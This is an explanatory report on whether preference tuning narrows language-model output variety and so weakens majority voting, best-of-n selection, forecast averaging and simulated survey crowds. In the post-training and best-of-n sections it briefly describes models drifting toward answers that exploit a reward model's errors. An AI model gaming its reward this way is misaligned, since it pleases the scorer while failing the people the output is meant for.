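# Does preference tuning undermine voting, best-of-n, forecast ensembles and simulated survey crowds?

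## Preference tuning and four ways of pooling samples

Preference tuning is a late stage in making an AI chatbot. Developers collect people's judgments about which of two answers is better, then adjust a language model that has already learned to predict text so that it produces more answers of the preferred kind. This tends to make the model's answers to any one prompt more alike, which matters for techniques that run the same prompt many times and pool the results by voting, selecting, averaging or treating the answers as responses from a survey crowd.

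### From next-word probabilities to an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that sum to one by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. A small program called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text. The model computes new scores for each position, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds.

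The decoder can take the most probable token every time. This is called greedy decoding, and it produces the same answer on every run under fixed conditions. The decoder can also draw each token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Two answers to the same prompt may then diverge at an early word and end up quite different. A *sample* is one complete answer drawn this way.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. The decoder divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax, so the probability of token i with score z_i becomes

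p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through the example of a customer-service program with four possible next steps, each treated as a single token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
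| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Changing the temperature T changes the gaps between the four options' probabilities but not their ranking. As T approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches one, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) traces the idea to work on probabilistic models by Ackley and colleagues in 1985.

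Temperature acts on one token at a time, which makes it a crude control over variety. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature is not equivalent to sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. A low temperature favors tokens with many moderately likely continuations, whereas sharpening whole answers favors tokens that lead to a few very likely ones. Raising the temperature makes every token choice more random, including those where only one token makes sense.

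Sampling at a single temperature is still the dominant approach, according to *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026). For models that reason at length before answering, providers usually suggest values between 0.6 and 1, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes, partly because lower values can trap a model in repetitive loops. Some commercial models no longer let users set the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that the model accepts only the default value of 1. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores. Anyone who pools samples from such a model has to rely on the variety that remains after training or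 vary the prompt.

### The stages of post-training

A *base model* is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a base model with a model built from it. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and keeps going, also mentioning John McCain, a law on internet gambling and the governor of Florida. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. All the further training that turned the base model into Tülu is called *post-training*, and a model that has been through post-training is a *tuned model*.

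The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good answers written by people or other models. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the standard recipe in 2022, used about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million. A base model may continue "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, but after supervised fine-tuning it answers "Paris".

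The next step is to collect preference data. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is far easier than writing an ideal answer. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The rater preferred the longer answer.

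From many thousands of such choices developers train a *reward model*, usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that emits a single number. The standard assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

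Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the raters' choices.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then puts the reward model to work. The language model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The danger is that the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. Push hard enough against it and the language model drifts towards answers that exploit its errors, such as padded or mannered prose that scores well and that human readers dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced.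 The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. A large β keeps the two close, and a small β gives the optimizer more room to chase reward. The best solution has an exact form, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

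Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, uses that exact form to avoid the need for a separate reward model. It trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. RLHF and DPO aim at the same objective, and "preference tuning" covers both.

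Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the raters with a program. The program compares a final number with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and returns a one or a zero. The Tülu 3 project introduced the name in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 model made the method famous. It is not preference tuning, since the reward doesn't depend on raters' preferences, though many tuned models have had both kinds of training.

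In practice, developers seldom run these stages in a simple sequence. According to Lambert, DeepSeek-R1 began with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, followed by a long run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It then returned to supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples and finished with reinforcement learning that mixed verifiable rewards and preference reward models. Nvidia built Nemotron 3 Ultra by merging more than ten specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude train in many rounds and have not published the full details.

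A study that compares a base model with its chat version measures the combined effect of every training stage between them and the data used in each. This complicates nearly every claim about how preference tuning affects variety, because calling the difference "the effect of RLHF" is a guess unless someone has examined the model between stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, make this criticism of earlier work, which had variously attributed the loss of diversity to DPO, the reward step and supervised fine-tuning without separating the method from its training data. They could examine the stages separately because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, released a saved copy after each one, along three parallel lines of training. Developers of commercial models don't give outsiders these intermediate copies.

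### Four procedures

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, suits questions with one short answer. Suppose a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she earn a day? The user prompts a model to reason step by step and draws five samples. Three correctly calculate that nine eggs remain and give $18. One leaves out the baking and gives $26, and another gets the last multiplication wrong and gives $16. A script extracts only the final figure from each sample and returns the most frequent one, $18.

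Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method with a problem of this sort in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They suspected that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to that sample did not improve on a plain count. Wang and colleagues used pretrained models without any fine-tuning, so their results give little evidence of how well voting works after preference tuning.

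Best-of-n selection keeps one of n samples. For example, a programmer can have a model write ten versions of a function that finds the median of a list, then run each version against a few tests. If seven fail on lists of even length, the programmer keeps one of the three that pass. With a perfect checker, the procedure succeeds whenever at least one sample is correct. The probability that at least one of k samples is correct is called *pass@k*.

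No test suite exists for a letter of condolence, but a reward model of the kind used in RLHF can score ten drafts, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The earliest work that Liu and colleagues list for this version is by Stiennon and colleagues, from 2020. A year later, Cobbe and colleagues trained a "verifier", a model that judges whether a solution to a math problem is correct. Wang and colleagues cite GSM8K scores of 35% for a fine-tuned GPT-3 by itself and 55% with a verifier ranking its solutions. However, Liu and colleagues point out that drawing more samples also raises the chance of finding one that exploits a learned judge's errors. Test suites largely avoid this problem.

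Averaging applies when the answer is a probability. To forecast whether a central bank will cut interest rates by March, someone can have a model work through the question five times, starting afresh each time. If the five runs (the usual word for samples in forecasting) end at 62%, 70%, 55%, 73% and 60%, the pooled forecast is their mean, 64%. Some forecasters take the median, which is less affected by a single extreme run. An early example of pooling estimates comes from 1907, when the statistician Francis Galton reported that the median of nearly 800 guesses at the weight of an ox at a livestock show was within 1% of the truth. Unlike the five runs, which all come from one model, those guesses came from separate people.

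The last technique uses a model in place of a survey sample. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned what real participants in American political surveys said about themselves into short first-person backstories. One describes a young, white, upper-class man who is conservative and a strong Republican, and stops just before he lists four words for supporters of the Democratic Party. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, completed it with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". For an old, poor, white woman who is a liberal and a strong Democrat, the completion was "Liberal", "Young", "Female" and "Poor". Repeating this for every participant produces a table of completions that a researcher can analyze like survey data. Because the backstories come from a survey with a known mix of people, the simulated crowd has that mix too, even though the people who write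 internet text do not.

Argyle and colleagues hired 2,873 people to judge such lists without knowing their source. The judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. This tests whether single answers look plausible, which is an easier standard to meet than matching the spread of opinion in a population. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes how the method has since spread through psychology, economics, sociology and marketing. Researchers still mostly generate the answers one at a time and reset the model after each prompt, according to *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026).

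Voting and simulated respondents both became known through work on models from before preference tuning was routine, but most people who use these techniques today use tuned models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a tuned model, prompted 200 times to draw one of two outcomes, produced the same one every time, although it could describe the correct 70/30 split in a single call. Karouzos and colleagues write that the loss of variety undermines methods that depend on varied samples. But fewer different answers to the egg problem may only mean fewer wrong ones, and a mistake that appears in every sample may already have been in the base model. The question for each of the four techniques is whether preference tuning weakens it, whether what the tuning removes is mostly error, or whether the mistakes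 that samples share have some other source.

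## Three answers to the question

Each of the three possible answers draws on published research. None of the researchers tested all four techniques, so applying their arguments to pooling sometimes requires an inference they did not make.

### Tuning removes variety that pooling needs

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, make the fullest case that preference tuning itself causes the damage.

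1. Repeated sampling pays off only if later samples bring something that earlier ones lacked.
2. Preference tuning gives the majority's favorite answer a far larger share of the samples than its share of the raters.
3. Some of the answers that become rare are correct solutions, or opinions that many people hold.
4. A tuned model therefore gains less from many samples than an equally capable model that had kept its variety.

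The second premise rests on a short proof. Suppose that a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and that the starting model gives each equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the reward model learns a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). The best solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β), so the tuned model's odds are

P(A) / P(B) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

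With β = 1, the model would reproduce the raters' split. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1, which raise the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer answer A, the odds are four to one. At β = 0.1, they become about a million to one, and the model gives answer A 99.9999% of the time.

They apply this to problem-solving with a hypothetical hard geometry problem. Among the solutions that raters prefer, 60% use classical geometric reasoning and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. At β = 0.1, the formula reduces the share of coordinate attempts from 40% to 1.7%. The chance that ten attempts include at least one with coordinates therefore falls from almost certain to about 16%.

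The formula describes the end point of an idealized optimization, and a real training run may stop well short of it. The argument also assumes that disagreement among raters is worth preserving, and Slocum and colleagues concede that it sometimes isn't. In the preference dataset they used, raters disagree 37% of the time, probably in large part because of random error. When disagreement is due to error, favoring the majority removes noise, much as a vote would.

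Karouzos and colleagues similarly found that voting helps little when correct answers are nearly identical. Among models of equal accuracy, those with more varied correct answers gained more from voting. However, the researchers attribute the loss of variety to the data that developers use throughout post-training, of which preference tuning is only one part.

If this account is right, tuned models should gain less from extra samples even in comparisons that hold accuracy fixed. The gap should be widest on hard problems where the model's most common approach fails, and a training method that preserves variety should restore the gains. Simulated surveys should get worse too. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a question about how to reduce income inequality, where 55% of people favor a higher minimum wage and the rest split among three other policies. A model that chooses the minimum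 wage 99% of the time fails to represent nearly all of the other 45%.

### Most of what disappears is error or repetition

A base model's variety includes a lot that nobody would want. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, point out that the ideal response to a math problem is the one correct answer, not an assortment of wrong ones. Their work and a later study by Shypula and colleagues support the first three of these premises:

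1. Many of a base model's samples are irrelevant, broken or wrong.
2. Much of the useful variety survives tuning, some of it inside single, longer answers.
3. Measures that count every sample alike therefore overstate the loss.
4. If pooling helps a tuned model less, the main reason is that each of its answers was better to begin with.

The fourth is an inference, since neither group tested voting or averaged forecasts.

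Lake and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. They drew five answers per question and measured the word overlap between each pair on a scale from 0 to 1. On the controversial questions, overlap rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model. This increase may not mean a serious loss of variety, because the chat answers were also about eleven times as long, and GPT-4's average helpfulness rating rose from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5.

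Lake and colleagues then checked whether tuning had removed useful material. For the open-ended requests, GPT-4 separately rated how fully a chat answer covered each base answer and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. On the controversial questions, most base answers were either yes or no, while the chat model was much more likely to present both sides. They describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers a range of reasonable views.

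They also tested whether a base model could imitate the chat model without further training. They gave the base model example answers and a summary of what to cover. On open-ended requests, its closest attempt overlapped with the chat model's answer by 0.33 on average, about the same as the overlap between two chat answers to the same request (0.34). This suggests that tuning mostly selects from behavior the base model already had.

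These results are good evidence about what a reader of one answer loses, which seems to be little, but weaker evidence about pooling answers. Five samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5 would seldom include the rare but correct approach in the geometry example. An answer that presents both sides also can't replace a population in which some people say yes and others say no. Lake and colleagues set aside questions about how well models reflect the opinions of different groups.

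Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built quality into the measure itself. They wrote 108 programming prompts that specify a function's input but leave its purpose open, and drew 32 programs for each. A program counts as valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input. Two programs count as the same if all their outputs match. In its simplest form, the measure is

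effective semantic diversity = number of different valid programs / number of programs drawn.

Suppose a base model produces eight working programs out of 32, all different, and a tuned model produces 30 that show 16 different behaviors. The base model scores 0.25 and the tuned model 0.5, even though nearly half the tuned model's working programs are duplicates. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in their results. Preference-tuned models scored 1.29 standard deviations above base models and 0.77 above models with only supervised fine-tuning. Among valid programs alone, they scored 1.31 below the supervised models, so tuning increased repetition, but it increased the number of working programs by more. The preference-tuned models also scored higher on 100 creative-writing prompts, where a language model judged both quality and similarity.

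This measure is close to right for best-of-n with a fixed number of samples, because duplicates and crashes both waste attempts. The results are weaker evidence about preference tuning specifically. On programs, DPO models had no statistically significant advantage over supervised ones, and the models that showed a clear gain were trained with reinforcement learning. That group mixes Llama 2 chat models, which Meta trained with RLHF, and Tülu 3 models, whose last training stage used verifiable rewards. Writing a program that runs without crashing is also much easier than solving a problem.

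On this account, most of the apparent loss should vanish once a comparison leaves out bad answers. One answer from a tuned model should also match or beat a pool of base-model answers. Karouzos and colleagues found this second effect on grade-school math, where voting helped the base model a great deal but a single answer from a tuned model still did better.

### Shared mistakes come from common training

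Even a perfectly preserved variety of samples would not help if the most common answer were wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with preference tuning. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found no consistent gain from pooling on questions that lack an external check, even across models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both err, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The argument that connects these findings to preference tuning is:

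1. Pooling cancels errors only to the extent that they are independent.
2. Samples from one model, and models from different companies, often make the same mistakes.
3. The models learn from overlapping text by similar methods, which gives them the same blind spots.
4. The shared mistakes would therefore mostly remain if developers skipped preference tuning.

The best support for the third premise comes from a test with no right answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. The choices of different models still correlated, by as much as 0.35, which shared factual knowledge can't explain.

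Shared tuning might still lead different models to make the same errors. All five models in the study had been post-trained, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues list "post-training incentives" among the causes, along with training data and objectives. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models, but they did not test whether tuning made a difference. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports forecast errors that correlate at 0.74 to 0.82 across three companies' models. It offers overlapping data, RLHF and similar architecture as possible explanations but does not separate their effects. So none of these studies establishes the fourth premise.

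A direct comparison only partly supports this answer. Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable, in both base and tuned models but more steeply in tuned ones. In a small comparison of similar-sized models from different families, base pairs scored between 0.01 and 0.04 and tuned pairs between 0.06 and 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance. Goel and colleagues suspect that developers fine-tune on similar instruction data. That would make post-training a source of shared mistakes, but it wouldn't show that preference tuning in particular is responsible.

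If shared training is the main cause, replacing a tuned model with its base version should leave most wrong majorities in place. Adding models from other companies should help less than one would expect from their number, and drawing more samples should raise agreement without raising accuracy.

### How each can be right about a different technique

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because pooling techniques use variety for different purposes. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety was also missing among correct answers. The share was 83% for instructions with checkable formatting rules, 57% to 64% for math, and 38% and under 10% for two sets of short programming tasks. The rest of the loss came from removing wrong answers. They conclude that those who call the loss harmful and those who call it quality control are both right, "in task-dependent proportions".

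Slocum and colleagues' case is strongest for best-of-n on hard problems. One success is enough, so an approach that appears in 2% of samples can help more than a small improvement in the other 98%. Shypula and colleagues' result matters more on easier tasks, where most of a base model's failures are crashes or simple mistakes and the tuned model is likely to produce more usable candidates.

Voting works only if wrong answers are rare or scattered. The correct answers don't have to vary, since 16 identical correct answers win the vote. When tuning removes scattered errors that the vote would have corrected anyway, voting adds less, but the user loses nothing. If the most common answer is a popular misconception, voting makes it more likely to be the final answer. Karouzos and colleagues found that voting lowered accuracy for all their models, including the base model, on a set of questions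 built around such misconceptions.

A similar distinction applies to averaged forecasts. Averaging cancels error that differs from run to run, so tuning that reduces only this error does not make the average worse. The argument from common training is about errors shared by every run, which averaging does not remove.

Simulated surveys are different because the spread of answers is the result the researcher wants. Tuning should not remove minority opinions as if they were errors, and the balanced answers Lake and colleagues describe would make every respondent a moderate. Losing variety is therefore harmful almost by definition, though a base model could also misrepresent a population if its training text did.

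### Where the accounts part

The first disagreement is over which training stage causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues trace it to the penalty term in preference tuning, but Karouzos and colleagues found that one line of Olmo 3 models lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning began. If that is typical, leaving out RLHF or DPO would not preserve much variety.

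Whether the lost answers contained useful information is harder to settle, because it depends on what counts as useful. Lake and colleagues found little of value missing from a chat model's answers to open-ended questions. A test relevant to pooling would have to look for rare correct solutions and minority opinions, which takes many more samples per question.

Kim and colleagues show that models from different developers often make the same errors. Attributing these errors to pretraining requires comparing base models with their tuned versions, and the comparison by Goel and colleagues suggests that both pretraining and tuning contribute.

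The accounts also imply different remedies. Slocum and colleagues propose a modified form of preference tuning that controls variety separately from closeness to the starting model. Karouzos and colleagues think changes during sampling can't solve the problem alone, and recommend drawing fine-tuning data from more sources. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. They would instead bring in information from outside the pool, through retrieval, tools or human feedback, or build models whose training has less in common.

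## What voting, selecting, averaging and simulating need from samples

### Independent draws that share a bias

Samples from one model on a single prompt are independent, like rolls of a loaded die, because the decoder draws each one from the same probabilities and nothing carries over between runs. Researchers often describe samples from one model as correlated, which is true across a set of questions but not within a single one. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) explains that, across questions, a second forecast from the same model adds little because it closely tracks the first.

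The correlation appears when someone combines results from many questions. Suppose a model answers the easy half of a test correctly in 90% of samples and the hard half in only 10%, so its overall accuracy is 50%. If we draw two samples for a random question and the first is correct, the question is probably an easy one, so the chance that the second is correct rises to 82%. The two results correlate at 0.64, although neither sample influenced the other.

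*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured both kinds of correlation in about 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of hard-to-measure quantities. After each model's average error on a question was subtracted, the errors of two samples had a correlation between −0.010 and +0.032. Across questions, the errors of two samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, because a model that was far too high or too low on a question was usually wrong by a similar amount every time. These were fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the 0.906 may not carry over to stronger ones, but the near-zero figure should carry over because it follows from how sampling works. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) found a similar contrast on 500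 competition math problems, with a correlation of 0.0007 within a problem and 0.40 across problems.

Samples are independent only if they come from an identical prompt. For one model, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that errors on the same question correlated at up to 0.65 until they accounted for differences in the prompt between batches of samples.

Samples from a model remain independent after preference tuning. A tuned model that gives the same answer 999 times in 1,000 still draws each answer separately. Tuning changes the distribution they are drawn from, and each pooling technique depends on a different feature of that distribution.

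A simple way to imitate the change is *sharpening*: raise every probability to the same power, greater than one, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one. Likely answers become more likely and unlikely ones fade. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show how this can come out of the RLHF objective. With a reward of c × ln P, the exp(reward / β) factor in that objective's best solution turns an answer's starting probability P into

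P × exp(c × ln P / β) = P^(1 + c/β).

With c = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the power is 10. Raters may unintentionally supply this kind of reward. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) reports that raters systematically favor familiar text, and argues that this is central to the loss of variety. Rewards also depend on accuracy, tone and other qualities, so sharpening accounts for only part of what preference tuning does.

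### Voting finds the most common answer

On a question with three possible answers, a model might give the correct one with probability 0.40 and the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. Raising each probability to the 10th power and rescaling gives 0.79, 0.21 and 0.01. This nearly doubles accuracy on a single sample but keeps the answers in the same order, so a large enough vote has the same winner.

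An answer's probability to the 10th power is the chance that ten independent samples all give that answer, which follows from a formula in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026). If someone drew samples in groups of ten and kept only the unanimous groups, 79% of those groups would be right. Sharpening the answers therefore gives each sample some of the effect of a vote.

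The outcome depends on which answer is correct. The table gives the accuracy of the same three-answer example, with ties broken at random.

| | One sample | Five votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer is correct, original model | 40% | 44% | 100% |
| Most common answer is correct, sharpened model | 79% | 93% | 100% |
| Second most common answer is correct, original model | 35% | 35% | 0% |
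| Second most common answer is correct, sharpened model | 21% | 7% | 0% |

In the first two rows, sharpening shrinks the gain from unlimited voting from 60 points to 21. The final answer is just as good and takes far fewer samples, so the smaller gain doesn't mean that sharpening damaged voting. In the last two rows, sharpening does harm any vote of limited size, because a small vote from the original model still had some chance of avoiding the most common answer, which is wrong.

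*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound on how quickly a vote settles. With K votes, the chance that the vote fails to return the most common answer is at most

(number of answers − 1) × exp(−K × lead² / 2),

where the lead is the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. Sharpening widens the lead in the example from 0.05 to 0.58. To push the bound below 5% takes 2,952 votes before sharpening and 22 after. The bound is cautious, and about 800 votes and seven votes are enough in practice, but the ratio is still more than a hundred to one.

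Voting can succeed when the correct answer makes up less than half the samples, as long as it is the most common answer. When Bay and Yearick analyzed 256 samples per problem from a small tuned model, the correct answer was the most common one on 45% of problems but made up more than half the samples on only 20%. On the rest of that 45%, voting worked because the wrong answers were scattered.

A reward can change which answer is most likely, which pure sharpening can't do. Suppose every sample with the same final answer earns the same reward. The RLHF formula then puts the 0.35 answer ahead of the 0.40 answer once its reward is higher by more than β × ln(0.40 / 0.35). At β = 0.1 that is about 0.013 points, or 50.3% of raters preferring it under the Bradley–Terry assumption. When two answers are close, a very slight preference among raters can therefore decide which one wins every later vote.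 This can correct a wrong majority or create one, depending on whether raters tend to prefer the right answer.

### When several lines of reasoning reach one answer

The three-answer example gives each answer a single probability. But a model that reasons before it answers assigns probabilities to complete texts, and several lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. Suppose one line of reasoning with probability 0.30 leads to answer A, and four others with probability 0.175 each lead to answer B. B's total probability is 0.70, so it wins a vote easily.

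Applying the 10th power to whole paths instead of answers reduces A's path to 0.30^10, or about 5.9 in a million. Each of B's paths becomes 0.175^10, and the four together come to about 0.11 in a million. After rescaling, A has 98% of the probability. The model's samples are now nearly unanimous, and the vote goes to A, which used to lose by more than two to one. A already overtakes B at a power of about 2.6, where the higher probability of A's path is enough to outweigh B's four paths.

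Arzhantsev and colleagues explain that different derivations of the same answer compete with each other when the power applies to complete texts, but jointly support that answer when the power applies to its total probability, summed over all derivations. Majority voting is the limit of this second kind of sharpening as the power grows.

This matters because training works on complete texts. Voting benefits when many derivations lead to the correct answer, but sharpening shifts probability toward the single most likely text, regardless of how many derivations reach each answer. That helps if the text reasons correctly, but if it contains a common mistake, the right answer loses the votes it would have received from several less common but sound derivations.

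Lowering the temperature can favor either A or B, depending on where the paths divide. Suppose the first token separates A's path from the four B paths, which split up only later. At a temperature of 0.1, the weights at that token are 0.30^10 for A and 0.70^10 for B, so B gets more than 99.9%. If all five paths start with different tokens, the same temperature gives A 98%. *Reasoning with Sampling* uses a similar two-token example, in which one sequence has probability 0.40 and two others have 0.25 each.

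### Selecting needs one correct sample

For best-of-n, suppose each sample is correct with probability p. The chance that k independent samples are all wrong is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.10, sixteen samples include a correct answer 81% of the time. If training cuts that probability to 0.001, the figure falls to 1.6%, and it would take about 1,685 samples to get back to 81%. A user who looks at single answers would hardly notice, because the error rate rises only from 90% to 99.9%. If the only other answer is a single wrong one with probability 0.90, sharpening the distribution by raising both probabilities to a power slightly above 3 and renormalizing is enough to cause this drop.

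The opposite happens when the correct answer is already the most common. In the three-answer example, sharpening raises pass@2 from 64% to 95%. A test usually contains questions of both kinds, so a model can improve on average while becoming worse at repeated attempts. Here is a two-question test with invented numbers:

| | Question 1, one sample | Question 2, one sample | Average, one sample | Average pass@16 |
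|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 35% | 91% |
| After training | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 51% |

The trained model is clearly better for someone who wants one answer, but the earlier model is much better for someone who can draw sixteen answers and check them reliably.

For the same reason, average accuracy can't predict pass@k. Bay and Yearick prove that a test's true pass@k is never higher than the formula gives for the average p, and is lower whenever questions differ in difficulty. If every question has p = 0.10, pass@16 is 81%. If the model always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the others, average accuracy is still 10%, but pass@16 is also 10% because more samples don't change the result on any question.

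All of this assumes a checker that recognizes a correct answer. With a learned reward model, the result also depends on how well the model ranks the candidates. Bay and Yearick point out that best-of-n is no better than a vote if the reward model simply gives common answers higher scores.

Sharpening is also a poor predictor of how any particular training run will turn out. Talwar and colleagues trained models to match a sharpened version of their starting distribution, and found that a modest amount of this training raised pass@k. They suggest the training brought out reasoning ability the models already had.

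### Averaging cancels only the noise

For a forecast, let y be the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let m be the average forecast the model would give over endless runs on the question, and σ² the variance of single runs around m. The mean of N runs equals m plus an average deviation d, so its squared error is

(m + d − y)² = (m − y)² + 2(m − y)d + d².

The deviations are as likely to pull the mean up as down, in the sense that d averages zero, so the middle term vanishes in expectation. The runs are independent, so the variance of their mean is σ²/N. This leaves

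expected squared error = (m − y)² + σ²/N.

Averaging more runs can make the second term, sampling noise, as small as the user likes, but it doesn't change the first. Suppose a model's forecasts that a central bank will cut rates average 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the bank does cut. The expected squared error is 0.1396 for one run and 0.1316 for the average of five, and it approaches 0.1296 as the number of runs grows. Using the median or leaving out extreme runs doesn't reduce the remaining error. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that if every run is off by the same amount, the pooled answer will be off by that amount under any such rule.

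Part of the first term may be luck. If the true chance of a cut is q, the expected value of (m − y)² is (m − q)² + q(1 − q). Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 0.64 has an expected Brier score of 0.23. Better training could remove only the bias, which is the gap between m and q.

If tuning reduces the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.03 and leaves m unchanged, a single run's score improves to 0.1305, while the average of many runs still scores 0.1296. As with voting, the gain from pooling almost disappears, but the pooled forecast is no worse than before.

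Sharpening can also change m, however. Suppose 60% of a model's runs forecast a 0.9 probability of a rate cut and 40% forecast 0.3, perhaps because they give different weight to an inflation report. The mean is 0.66. Sharpening with the 10th power gives the first group 98% of the runs and moves the mean to 0.89. If the bank cuts rates, the squared error of the average falls from 0.12 to 0.01. If it doesn't, the error rises from 0.44 to 0.79. The lower forecasts reflected a real doubt about the cut and kept the average moderate.

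### How many independent forecasters a crowd is worth

Pooling forecasts from different people or different models requires another calculation, because their errors can be correlated. Suppose n forecasters have errors that average zero over a set of questions, each with variance σ², and that any two of them have error correlation r. The variance of their mean error contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n²:

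[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

Independent forecasters would need only σ²/(their number). Setting the two expressions equal gives the *effective number* of forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, this approaches but never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.6, two forecasters are worth 1.25 independent ones, ten are worth 1.56, and no number of forecasters is worth more than 1.67. Bay and Yearick trace the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reached a similar conclusion about dependent sources in general and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

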